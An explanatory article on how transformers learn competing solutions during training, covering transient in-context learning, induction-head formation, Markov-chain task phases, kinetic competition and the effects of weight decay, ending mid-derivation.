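# Transient and Suppressed Algorithms in Transformer Training: When a Faster-Learned Solution Hides a Slower One

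## What it means for one solution to hide another

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. During training, it can learn more than one method for the same task, and these may form at different times. If two methods both give the right answers on the training data, accuracy and loss, the usual measures of training progress, do not show which one produces the answers or whether the other exists. Researchers study this mostly in small transformers trained on artificial tasks, where they can work out the possible methods in advance.

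A *solution* is a particular way of computing the answer, implemented by some of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When two solutions are available on the same data, the *fast* one forms in fewer training steps than the *slow* one. A fast solution can keep a slow one from forming, outweigh it while it forms, or be replaced by it later.

### How a transformer computes an answer

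A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers, sometimes images) and predicts what comes next. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's *width*. The small models in this field often have a width of 64 or 128. Each layer reads these vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back. The running total at each position is the *residual stream*. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, layer ℓ does two additions in turn:

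h′ = hℓ₋₁ + Attn(hℓ₋₁), then hℓ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part, Attn, consists of several *attention heads* that work in parallel and move information between positions. Each head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it may draw on. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the head converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream at the current position.

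The *feedforward layer* (MLP, for multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Very roughly, attention heads move information between positions, while feedforward layers transform it and often supply stored facts.

After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a *logit*, for each possible answer. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of answer i is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of e raised to each answer's logit. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

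*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) works out in detail how each logit is a sum of contributions, one from each component (leaving aside a normalization step that rescales them). This follows because the residual stream is a sum of everything the components have written to it, and the unembedding is linear. Two groups of components can therefore raise the logits of two different answers at once, and the output shows only the total. A group of heads, feedforward layers and connections that together carry out one solution is called a *circuit*.

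Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. For each example, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Each step calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this many thousands or millions of times. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct logit has magnitude 1 − p, so it shrinks as the model becomes confidently right. Gradient descent doesn't specify how the model should reach the answer, so any change that raises the correct logit helps lower the loss, whichever circuit it belongs to.

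### Two ways to complete the same sequence

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on images of handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label. Their sequences had eight character-label pairs and then a final character to label. Reduced to the minimum, a training sequence looks like this:

X 23 Y 24 X ?

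The answer is 23, and the network can get it in two ways. Character X always has the label 23 during training, so the network can store that association in its weights and ignore the rest of the sequence. This is *in-weights learning* (IWL). The network can also find the earlier X in the sequence and copy the label after it. This is *in-context learning* (ICL), which means answering from examples or statistics in the input without changing the weights.

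The best-understood circuit for in-context learning takes two attention layers. In the first layer, a "previous-token" head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the vector at 23 carries a mark meaning "preceded by X" and the vector at 24 carries one meaning "preceded by Y". In the second layer, a head at the final X compares its query with those marks, finds the best match at 23, attends there, and adds to the logit of 23. This second-layer head is called an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what followed it. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. The heads still attended to the right places when tested on random tokens repeated three times, where learned knowledge of which tokens tend to follow which could not help.

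On X 23 Y 24 X, the stored association and the induction head agree. They agree on every other training sequence too, so an accuracy of 100% is what either would produce alone and what both would produce together. More training data of the same kind would not help. What separates them is a *conflict input*, a test input built so that two solutions give different answers. Here it is enough to swap the labels:

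X 24 Y 23 X ?

A network answers 24 if it relies on the context and 23 if it relies on its weights. Singh and colleagues used this swap as one of their tests. In one set of runs, models trained on 12,800 character classes followed the context on more than half of the swapped sequences for a time, while models trained on 1,600 classes stayed below half throughout training. The solution that determines the output on conflict inputs is the *dominant* one.

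Training accuracy can also fail to distinguish two solutions when each network holds only one. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 distinct numbers, changing only the random initial weights. The models they compared all sorted perfectly. When they removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted every list correctly, while the others dropped to an accuracy of about zero, and almost none fell in between. The two groups had learned different algorithms. A shuffled run of consecutive integers is a conflict input for them, because models that use one attention layer fail to sort it and models that use both succeed. Random training lists almost never look like that, so training accuracy did not reveal the weakness.

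### The same output from four different states

A slow solution can already be working even when the model gives the fast solution's answer. Suppose a conflict input has two possible answers, A and B, whose logits both start at 0. The fast solution adds 4 to the logit of A, and the slow solution adds 2 to the logit of B. The probability of B is then e² / (e⁴ + e²), or 0.12, and the model answers A. Without the fast solution, the probability of B would be e² / (e⁰ + e²), or 0.88, although the slow solution adds the same 2 in both cases.

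On a training input, both solutions favor the correct answer. The fast solution adds 4 to its logit and the slow one adds 2, and the total of 6 gives a probability of 0.998 and a loss of about 0.002. The fast solution alone would also get the answer right, with a probability of 0.982 and a loss of 0.018. The loss falls when the slow solution forms, but it would fall by the same amount if the fast solution's contribution grew from 4 to 6 and the slow one never formed, so we can't tell from the loss curve which happened.

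A solution that does not show in a model's behavior can be in one of four states. It is *unformed* if training never built it, *partial* if some of its circuit exists but not enough to work, *masked* if the circuit is complete but something else outweighs it, and *dismantled* if the circuit was once complete but training has since overwritten it. With the fast solution fixed at 4, the numbers might be as follows.

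| State of the slow solution | What it adds to B | Model's answer | Probability of B | Probability of B without the fast solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unformed | 0 | A | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Partial | 0.5 | A | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Masked | 2 | A | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Dismantled | 0 (earlier, 2) | A | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The answer is A in every row. Knowing the exact probability helps only a little more, because someone who sees only the output doesn't know how much each solution contributes. For example, a fast solution that adds only 2, with no slow solution present, also gives B a probability of 0.12.

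*Ablation*, the removal or neutralizing of a component, identifies the masked case in this table. It cannot distinguish a solution that never formed from one that was dismantled, which requires copies of the weights saved earlier in training. Partial circuits are also hard to classify, since half a circuit may add nothing. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes networks whose first layer attends to the previous item, as an induction head requires, but whose second layer averages over the whole sequence instead of looking for a match. Ablation would not uncover a working induction head in these networks, even though part of the circuit is present.

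The arithmetic also assumes that the two solutions are separate, but they often share parts. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) follows a two-layer network as it loses in-context learning. The first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position, while the second-layer heads stayed nearly unchanged as part of the new solution. When solutions share parts, removing one can break the other, so a fully formed solution may look like one that never formed.

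A model can lose a working circuit quickly. In *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), a circuit that had already formed fell to chance performance within 200 steps once the training data no longer contained anything that supported it. This was forgetting rather than replacement by a rival, because the experimenters had changed the data.

### Three time courses

Early in training, the fast solution often dominates and accuracy on the training data is high. Training can then proceed in three ways.

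The fast solution may dominate for a while before the slow one takes over. If this happens while training continues on the same data, the fast solution is *transient*. In the character-labeling experiments of Singh and colleagues, in-context learning rose and later faded while the training loss kept falling. At the end of such a run, the fast solution is the one that needs explaining, since it may be masked or dismantled.

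A fast solution may also prevent the slow one from forming. Gibson and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can memorize the chains and recognize which one it is seeing, or it can use an induction head to estimate the transition frequencies from the sequence. When the set contained few chains, the networks memorized them and did not develop the induction head. At 94 chains, near the boundary between these two solutions, the outcome varied with the random seed. Some networks formed the induction head early, and others had not formed it after 50,000 training steps. "Never formed" always means within the length of the run, which here was long compared with the time the successful networks needed. The worked example suggests why a solution that starts late would learn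 more slowly. Once a fast solution gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98, the pressure on the correct logit is only 0.02, compared with 0.5 when the two answers were equally likely.

The remaining possibility is that the slow solution forms unseen and then takes over. This happens in *grokking*, where a network first memorizes its training examples and much later begins to answer new ones correctly. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that in networks trained on modular addition, the general circuit took shape over thousands of passes through the data while performance on unseen sums remained poor. The slow solution went from unformed to partial to masked before test accuracy improved.

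A snapshot from the early period is not enough to distinguish these courses, which differ in the state of the slow solution and in how training affects it afterwards.

### Fast and general are independent

The faster-learned solution can be either the more general or the less general of the two. In grokking, the network memorizes first and learns the general method later. In transient in-context learning, the network first learns an induction-style solution, which can handle character-label pairings the network has never seen, and later comes to rely on stored associations instead. Singh and colleagues called this, in a sense, the opposite of grokking.

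The order can even reverse within one task and one architecture. In the Markov-chain experiments, the induction head is the general solution because it also works on chains outside the training set. With a small set of training chains, memorization forms first. With an intermediate number, the induction head forms first and memorization later replaces it. Above the boundary between these two cases, the time the induction head needs does not depend on the number of chains, but memorization takes longer to replace it as the number grows. How fast a solution is learned therefore depends on the training data and does not indicate how well the solution will work on new inputs.

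Simplicity is also an unreliable guide to which solution works better on long inputs. In the sorting experiments of Gatmiry and colleagues, models that used both attention layers could sort lists much longer than those in training, while the simpler one-layer models could not. When the same architecture had to find the smallest number in a list, the one-layer solution performed better on long inputs.

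## In-context learning that appears and then fades

Large language models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, although early developers did not design the training for this. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause in the training data. In ordinary text, a rare name that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon, a pattern called *burstiness*. When an item is too rare to memorize but tends to recur within a passage, looking back at its last appearance is a good way to predict what follows it.

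The experiments testing this idea used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence held eight images with fixed labels and then a final image, the *query*, for the network to label. In a bursty sequence, three of the eight images showed the query's character. A second character appeared three times, so the network could not succeed by giving the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, the eight images were random and usually none showed the query's character.

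The larger the share of bursty sequences, the more the networks learned in context and the less they stored in their weights. They could also learn in context from characters they had not seen in training. In some runs, in-context learning declined after an early rise because the training data included non-bursty sequences, which a network can solve only with stored labels. When every sequence was bursty, Chan and colleagues saw no decline before they stopped training at 500,000 steps.

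### Training a hundred times longer

In 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues made every sequence bursty and trained for up to 50 million steps. Their standard transformer had 12 layers and a width of 64, and it learned 1,600 characters. Each step used 32 sequences, so a full run covered 1.6 billion. Each character served as the query about a million times, which gave the network ample opportunity to memorize the characters. It had little opportunity to memorize sequences, because the images can combine in about 10²⁷ ways and the same sequence almost never came up twice.

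Two tests measured the two solutions separately. The test of in-context learning shows four images each of two characters and randomly assigns one character the label 0 and the other the label 1 for each sequence, so the labels from training don't help. The query is another image of one of the two characters. Only 0 and 1 count as answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The test of in-weights learning shows characters with their usual labels, but none of them is the query's character. The network can't get the answer from the context and has to choose from all the labels it has learned, so a guess is right one time in 1,600.

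In both runs, which started from different random seeds, accuracy on the in-context test rose, peaked later than the point where Chan and colleagues had stopped training, and then fell. Meanwhile, accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly. The networks answered the training sequences perfectly, and their training loss kept falling. The data did not require this change, because in-context learning alone can solve every bursty sequence.

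The fall to chance on the in-context test suggests that the in-context circuit itself had weakened and was not just masked by the stored association. Only the answers 0 and 1 count on this test. If the stored label of character X is 23, the stored association gives no reason to prefer 0 to 1. So if the contributions of the two solutions simply added up, in-context learning could still choose correctly between 0 and 1, however strong the stored association became.

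With swapped labels, as in X 24 Y 23 X ?, the stored label competes with the one in context. In shorter runs with 12,800 characters, Singh and colleagues saw accuracy on swapped sequences start to fall when accuracy on the standard in-context test had not yet declined. In-context learning seems to have lost its dominance first and stopped working only later.

Accuracy on the in-weights test stayed low for a long time, even in networks whose in-context learning had faded. One reason is that bursty training sequences always contain the correct label, but the test sequences do not. Accuracy improved when the researchers placed the correct label next to an unrelated character. In their 2025 follow-up, Singh and colleagues found that a smaller network's final strategy was a hybrid, *context-constrained in-weights learning* (CIWL), which uses stored associations to choose among the labels in the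 input.

Researchers have since found transience in different systems. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it in a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) found a similar order in kernel regression, which compares inputs using a fixed measure of similarity and forms no circuits. On a linear regression task, their models first approximated the general solution and then, with more data, moved toward memorizing the training tasks. The loss of an induction head therefore can't explain every case.

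### What changes the peak and the decay

Singh and colleagues varied the network and the data to see whether in-context learning would last. Depth had no consistent effect. An 18-layer network reached a lower peak accuracy than a 12-layer one, and accuracy declined at roughly the same rate at all depths. Wider networks peaked higher and declined more slowly.

How a network gets its depth may still affect how much in-context learning it keeps. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same early rise and gradual decline in an ordinary 12-layer transformer, averaged over four seeds. It also covers networks that start shallow and gain layers during training, and networks that pass their vectors through the same layers several times. Over the same training period, both kinds kept more in-context learning than the ordinary network but were worse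 at in-weights learning.

Adding characters and adding images per character both enlarge the dataset, but they affected in-context learning differently. With 15 or 20 images per character instead of 10, in-context learning reached a higher peak but then declined faster. With more characters, it also peaked higher but declined more slowly. Singh and colleagues obtained 12,800 characters by rotating and mirroring the originals, then compared two datasets of 256,000 images each. One had 12,800 characters with 20 images each, and the other had 1,600 characters with 160 images each. In-context learning was stronger and lasted longer with more characters, and the extra variety from having 160 images per character had become a disadvantage.

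A likely reason is that each character is the query only an eighth as often when there are 12,800 characters as when there are 1,600, so the network has fewer chances to memorize its label. But frequency is probably not the whole explanation. Chan and colleagues had compared networks trained on different numbers of characters after the same number of exposures per character, and the networks with 1,600 characters still memorized much more slowly.

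In both datasets all characters were equally common, whereas in language a few words are very frequent and most are rare. A *Zipf distribution* imitates this skew by making the probability of the item at rank x proportional to x^(−α). An exponent α of 0 makes all items equally common, and a larger exponent concentrates more of the data on the most common items. With 1,600 characters, the most common one accounts for about 13% of draws when α is 1 and about 61% when α is 2.

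At an exponent of 1, in-context learning peaked much later than with equally common characters, and it declined slowly afterward. At an exponent of 2, it never appeared. The ten most common characters make up about 94% of draws at that exponent, so a network can get nearly every answer right by memorizing ten labels.

Chan and colleagues had called an exponent of 1 a sweet spot, where their networks stored the labels of the ten most common characters and still learned rare ones from the context. Many natural languages have an exponent close to 1. The longer runs of Singh and colleagues suggest that this coexistence depends on when training stops. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) offers a theoretical model in which rare items favor in-context learning at first, but with enough training the network sees even these items often enough to learn them in its weights.

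Singh and colleagues also replaced the images with token vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models made by Meta. They grouped similar tokens into 3,200 classes of five. One class, for example, contained tokens for Britain, England and Madrid. They built eight datasets this way from four sizes of LLaMA. In-context learning was harder to obtain than with images, and from one random initialization it never emerged. Whenever it emerged, it faded sooner and from a lower peak than with images. The datasets had only half as many items as the standard image set, which may explain why it faded sooner. These results show that transience is not limited to handwritten characters. They are weaker evidence about language models, because only the input vectors came from one and the networks still learned arbitrary labels from artificial sequences.

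### Weight decay can preserve in-context learning

None of these changes to the data made in-context learning permanent. A more effective measure was *L2 regularization*, a form of weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The penalty pulls each weight toward zero, and λ sets the strength of the pull. Singh and colleagues tried it because they expected it might slow the loss of in-context learning, since weight decay can help bring about the opposite change, grokking.

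Raising λ, the strength of the penalty on large weights, made the decline gentler, until in-context learning lasted through the end of training. In some of these runs, in-weights learning appeared and then faded instead. When λ exceeded 0.0001, however, in-context learning faded again, and in-weights learning did not replace it, since accuracy on the in-weights test never rose above zero. Presumably the penalty was then too strong for the network to keep weights large enough to do the task well.

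Singh and colleagues concluded that the in-context solution has a lower *norm*, meaning that it needs a smaller sum of squared weights. In an invented example, in-context learning might reach a prediction loss of 0.010 with a sum of squares of 1,000, while in-weights learning reaches 0.002 with 1,400.

| λ | Total loss, in-context | Total loss, in-weights | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.002 | In-weights |
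| 0.00001 | 0.020 | 0.016 | In-weights |
| 0.00005 | 0.060 | 0.072 | In-context |

The preference changes at λ = 0.00002, where the difference in penalty (400λ) equals the difference in prediction loss (0.008). The real solutions plausibly differ in this way, because a single rule for matching and copying works for every character, while storing labels requires something specific to each character. But the researchers inferred the difference from which solution survived the penalty and did not measure the two circuits separately.

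The effect also depended on where they applied the penalty. In-context learning still faded when they penalized only the attention layers, but it lasted longer when they penalized only the feedforward layers or only the network that turned images into vectors. This fits other evidence that transformers store much of their knowledge in feedforward layers, and suggests the penalty preserves in-context learning largely by hindering the competing solution.

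Weight decay can also have the opposite effect. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained a much smaller network, with one attention layer followed by a three-layer feedforward network, to label random vectors. In-context learning faded only if they penalized the attention weights more heavily than the feedforward weights, and a heavier penalty on attention made it fade sooner. They attribute the fading to the penalty, which constantly shrinks the attention weights, while the gradient that maintains those weights weakens as the feedforward network memorizes the labels.

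That account cannot explain why the 12-layer networks lost in-context learning, since they had no weight decay. In Nguyen and Reddy's analysis, the two solutions use separate parts of the model and their contributions add up, so they do not compete for the same weights. In a larger transformer they may compete, and a uniform penalty can then affect both in ways that are hard to separate. In both sets of experiments, penalizing the feedforward layers was better for in-context learning than penalizing attention, but the results do not support a general rule that weight decay preserves in-context learning.

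### When in-weights learning comes first

On some tasks the order is reversed. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) starts from a comparison with biology. An animal can adjust to its surroundings within its lifetime, which biologists call plasticity, while evolution can fix a trait in the genes over many generations. Plasticity tends to be useful when surroundings change often and give reliable signs of their current state. The corresponding factors in training are *environmental stability* (how well the right answers hold from one training step to the next) and *cue reliability* (how accurate the examples in the context are).

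They trained four-layer transformers of width 128 for 50,000 steps on two tasks. In the Omniglot task, every character has the label 0 or 1, and the network sees two labeled images before the query, one of them showing the query's character. Labels can change during training, and the label in the context can be wrong. In the other task, the network sees ten points from a sine curve, A sin(x + φ), and predicts the height of the curve at another x. The amplitude A and the phase φ, written together as θ, change at every training step:

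θₜ = α θₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) θ̃ₜ

Here θ̃ₜ is a new random draw and α is the stability. Random noise in the ten points makes the cues less reliable.

To see which solution was dominant, Ku and colleagues gave the networks contexts that conflicted with the current training task. They measured the error E_ICL relative to the answer that the context implied and the error E_IWL relative to the answer from training, and calculated a preference score:

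S = E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL)

A score near 1 means that the network follows the context, and a score near 0 that it follows its weights.

With completely stable labels, the Omniglot networks first used the context and then gradually shifted to stored labels, as in the earlier experiments. On the sine task with α = 0.8, the networks started with in-weights learning and relied more on the context only later, most clearly when the points had little noise.

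A stored curve is useful even though the actual curve changes at every step, because the update rule keeps the curves similar. Each θ is partly an average of earlier draws, so its variance settles at (1 − α)/(1 + α) times the variance of the new draws. At α = 0.8 that is one ninth, so the spread in amplitude and phase is only a third of what it would be with a fresh draw each time. A single average curve is therefore a fair guess at every step, and a network can learn it quickly. Working out the actual curve from ten points is more accurate but takes longer to learn, because the network must carry out some form of regression within its layers.

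Ku and colleagues tested whether the solution that is easier to learn comes first. They trained networks in settings that strongly favored a single solution and measured how hard each one was to learn by adding up the loss over the whole run. In-context learning had the lower total loss on Omniglot, and in-weights learning had the lower total loss on the sine task. In both cases, the solution with the lower total loss had dominated early in the original runs.

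Their final preferences are harder to interpret. The Omniglot networks still strongly preferred the context after 50,000 steps when the labels never changed and the context was always right, as in the 2023 experiments. Ku and colleagues suggest that memorizing the labels may have been too difficult. The runs may also have been too short to show a decline, since Chan and colleagues saw none under similar conditions after 500,000 steps.

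Ku and colleagues tested the effect of learning difficulty more directly by making memorization easier. They cut the number of characters from 1,623 to 100. If queries are drawn at random, seeing every character at least once takes about 13,000 queries on average with 1,623 characters, but only about 520 with 100. With the full set, the networks relied on the context throughout. With 100 characters, they began with in-weights learning, at a score below 0.2, and later switched to the context. In this test, one context label in 20 was wrong, and each character's label changed about once every 2,000 steps. These changes kept making stored labels out of date, which probably helped in-context learning eventually replace in-weights learning.

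## How a fast solution can stop a slow one from forming

The solution that forms first sometimes prevents the slower one from forming at all, rather than giving way to it. The clearest evidence comes from networks trained on Markov chains, because researchers can write the likely solutions as formulas and compare a network's predictions with each one.

### The Markov-chain task

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced the task. Each Markov chain has ten states and a table that gives the probability of each next state for each current state. Before training, the researchers draw K such tables at random and keep them fixed. To make a training sequence, they pick one of the K chains and run it for a few hundred steps, and the network has to predict each next state. The network gets new sequences at every training step,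 but they always come from the same K chains, so K is the *task diversity* of the data.

A network can memorize the K tables and recognize which chain it is seeing, or it can generalize from the current sequence alone. Either strategy can use single-state statistics (how often each state occurs) or pair statistics (how often one state follows another), which gives four predictors.

A smaller example shows how they differ. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two training chains. At each step, the first chain changes state with probability 0.9, and the second stays in the same state with probability 0.9. The sequence so far is A B A B A B A. The generalizing predictors add one to each count, to allow for events that have not occurred yet.

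| Predictor | Calculation | Probability that B is next |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state, generalizing | B is 3 of the 7 states: (3 + 1) / (7 + 2) | 0.44 |
| Pair, generalizing | B followed A 3 times out of 3: (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) | 0.80 |
| Single-state, memorizing | Both chains visit A and B equally often, so they get equal weight: (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 | 0.50 |
| Pair, memorizing | Six changes in a row are 531,441 times likelier under the first chain | 0.90 |

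The pair-memorizing predictor does best on the training chains, because recognizing a known chain takes less of the sequence than estimating an unknown one. But it fails on chains outside the training set, where the pair-generalizing predictor still works. An induction head implements the pair-generalizing predictor by averaging over the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

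Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 4 to 2,048 chains and used two tests to see which predictor each network resembled. In the first, they shuffled the input sequence, which preserves the single-state statistics but destroys the pair statistics. In the second, they gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training tables than to a fresh set of random tables. They also fitted each network's output as a mixture of the four predictors.

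The combinations of K and training time fell into four regions, or *phases*, one for each predictor. Networks ended up memorizing when trained on few chains and generalizing from pairs when trained on many. After 839 training steps, the error on new chains dropped abruptly as the number of training chains passed about 64.

Gibson and colleagues found the same four phases in similar networks. Almost all their networks started with the single-state generalizing predictor. Networks trained on few chains then moved to single-state memorization and gradually to pair memorization. Networks trained on more chains jumped from the first predictor to the induction head, and some of them later switched to memorization. The order can depend on details of the architecture. When Park and colleagues changed how the network represents positions, a network trained on 128 chains spent a long time on single-state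 memorization before using either kind of pair statistics.

With few chains, networks end up memorizing because memorization eventually gives the lower loss. This does not explain why networks just below the boundary never form an induction head earlier in training, even though the same architecture forms one with slightly more chains.

### How an early lead grows

Gibson and colleagues explain the boundary with a simplified picture in which two circuits, a and b, each assign a probability to the correct next state. The network's prediction is a weighted average of the two:

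π = θπₐ + (1 − θ)π_b

The weight θ, between 0 and 1, acts as a gate that sets how much each circuit counts. The loss is −ln π, so gradient descent pushes the gate in proportion to

−∂L/∂θ = (πₐ − π_b) / π

This is positive when circuit a currently gives the better prediction, so θ rises and a counts for more. If the two circuits use separate weights, the push on any weight v in circuit b is

−∂L/∂v = [(1 − θ) / π] × ∂π_b/∂v

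The last term measures how much changing the weight would improve circuit b. The factor in front of it depends on the gate and shrinks as the gate moves toward circuit a. Suppose circuit a gives the correct state a probability of 0.6 and circuit b gives it 0.2.

| θ | Combined probability π | Factor for circuit a, θ/π | Factor for circuit b, (1 − θ)/π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
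| 0.9 | 0.56 | 1.61 | 0.18 |

With the gate in the middle, both circuits have a factor of 1.25. When the gate reaches 0.9, the factor for b has fallen to 0.18 and the factor for a has risen to nine times that. Circuit b would have had a factor of 5 on its own (θ = 0).

Circuit b may eventually be able to reach a probability of 0.9, while circuit a can never exceed 0.6. But the gate shifts back toward b only after b has overtaken a, and b has to get from 0.2 to 0.6 while receiving only a fraction of the gradient. If the gate moves faster than the circuits learn, a small early lead can decide which solution forms, regardless of which would be better at the end of training. Gibson and colleagues call this *kinetic competition*.

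A real transformer has no single gate, and its components add logits instead of averaging probabilities. The argument therefore suggests what might happen in a transformer but isn't derived from the transformer's equations. Adding logits does have a similar effect, though, because any circuit that makes the network confident reduces the gradient for the others.

### Evidence that speed sets the boundary

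To find the lower diversity threshold, Gibson and colleagues scored how closely the second attention layer behaved like an induction head. They counted the head as formed if the score passed 0.45 within 10,000 training steps, which put the threshold at about 94 chains.

The mixed outcomes at 94 chains, described earlier, come from 64 networks with different random initial weights. Their formation times had two peaks, with few in between. Kinetic competition explains this, because a small difference at the start can grow until one circuit receives nearly all the gradient. A limit on how many chains a network can store would not easily explain it, since all 64 networks were the same size and had the same chains to learn.

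A more direct test is to change how fast one circuit learns and see whether the threshold moves. Gibson and colleagues split the first layer's attention to the previous state, which the induction head needs, into one tenth and nine tenths of its value, and let gradients pass only through the smaller part. This cut the component's gradient to a tenth of its usual size without changing the outputs the network computed from any given weights. The threshold roughly doubled in these networks, which they trained ten times as long to allow for the slower learning.

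This experiment separates the effect of speed from that of capacity. A network trained on, say, 150 chains has the same size, data and range of possible solutions in both versions, but it forms an induction head in the ordinary version and memorizes in the slowed one. Since the slowed network has room to store 150 chains, the ordinary network does too, so a lack of room can't be what forced it to generalize.

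Pair memorization also relies on attention to the previous state, so the change could have slowed it as well as the induction head. But the induction head first competes with single-state memorization, which doesn't need this attention. In control runs with few chains, networks memorized at their normal speed.

In a second experiment, Gibson and colleagues sped up memorization by telling the second feedforward layer which chain had produced the sequence. The threshold rose about tenfold. In control runs with many chains, the induction head formed at its usual time, so the change came from faster memorization. But this result is weaker evidence against a capacity limit, because a network that no longer has to identify the chain may also have more room to store the tables. The threshold could therefore also rise under a capacity limit.

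Park and colleagues reduced the number of states from ten to two, so the model had to store only 2 independent probabilities per chain instead of 90. The induction head then almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. This result has the same ambiguity, because memorization had become both faster and less demanding.

But networks trained on somewhat more than 94 chains also eventually memorize them, so they have the capacity to store that many. This is further reason to think the lower threshold depends on speed. Gibson and colleagues do attribute a second, much higher threshold to limited capacity.

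### Why the induction head forms late and suddenly

The induction head loses this competition when there are few chains because it makes almost no visible progress for a long time. The training loss plateaus at the level of the single-state predictor and then drops steeply.

The head has two parts, and each is of little use without the other. δ measures how strongly the first layer favors the previous position, and β measures how strongly the second layer favors positions whose mark matches the current state. If δ is zero, the mark at each position is an average of everything that came before, so the second layer has little to match. If β is zero, the second layer's attention doesn't depend on the marks. Near the start of training, most of the benefit therefore depends on the product βδ. When both are 0.01, the product is 0.0001, and the loss is nearly flat. The product also doesn't determine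 a direction, because two negative values give the same product as two positive ones.

Gibson and colleagues worked out why networks still find the induction head reliably. They reduced the transformer to eight learned numbers plus a set of preferences for relative positions, and studied how the loss changes near the plateau when the number of chains is unlimited. They found two weak statistical effects that push δ and β in the right direction.

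The first is that a randomly drawn chain has a slight tendency to return to a state after two steps. The state just before the current one is therefore a weak clue to the next state, and the first layer gains a little from attending to it. The second effect involves states that often follow the current one. At positions where such a state occurs, the current state has often just come up, so it is slightly overrepresented in the average that the first layer has written there. The second layer gains a little by favoring these positions. The resulting growth rates near the plateau are

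dδ/dt ≈ F / (3N) and dβ/dt ≈ I·H / (3N)

Here N is the sequence length, and F and I are positive numbers that measure the strength of the two effects. F is only about 0.08 for ten states. H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is roughly ln N. H appears because the effect at position i is about 1/i, and the gradient sums these effects over the sequence.

Both quantities therefore grow slowly and steadily while the loss hardly changes. Once they reach about 1, the exponentials in the softmax quickly sharpen the attention, each part makes the other more useful, and the loss falls steeply.

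To test this account, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random draw. This removes the first effect and leaves the second nearly intact. The theory predicts that β will still grow in proportion to time, while δ will grow with the square of time, because only the growth of β now drives δ. Simulations of the reduced network showed both patterns.

The equations also predict how long the plateau lasts. β grows faster than δ, and when the network predicts only the state after the full sequence, β's growth rate is proportional to ln N / N, so the formation time is proportional to N / ln N. When the network predicts the next state at every position, as language models do in training, the formation time is proportional to 2N / (ln N)². Increasing N from 256 to 1,024 states per sequence would make the plateau about 3.2 times as long in the first case and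 2.6 times as long in the second.

In a more standard two-layer network, these formulas held when Gibson and colleagues used plain gradient descent and a separate learned preference for each relative position. With AdamW, a common optimizer that rescales each gradient by its recent size, the formation time barely changed with sequence length when the network predicted every position. The formulas also failed with rotary position encoding, which builds positions into the queries and keys. The networks with the threshold of 94 used both AdamW and rotary encoding, so the formulas do not predict how long their plateau lasts, though the two weak effects may still influence their training.

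Memorization progresses during this plateau. It takes longer when there are more chains, but forming the induction head does not. So when there are few chains, the model memorizes them before the induction head forms, and when there are many, the induction head forms first.

### A one-layer network in equations

Nguyen and Reddy developed a quantitative theory of this kind of competition for the one-layer network described earlier. Its training data consist of K random vectors, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. Each sequence contains N labeled vectors, usually 100, and then repeats one of them without its label. The network can either memorize the K labels or copy the label of the matching vector in the sequence. It switched from memorization to in-context learning at a K of about 10,000.

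The theory assumes that the feedforward network only memorizes, that the attention layer only copies, and that their logits add up:

probability of +1 = σ(z_memory + z_context), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

It also assumes that two numbers describe the attention layer. One is β, which again measures how strongly attention favors a match, and the other is w, the weight that the copied label gets in the output. Both start near zero. Their growth then follows

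dw/dt = (c/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c/N)·w·e^β

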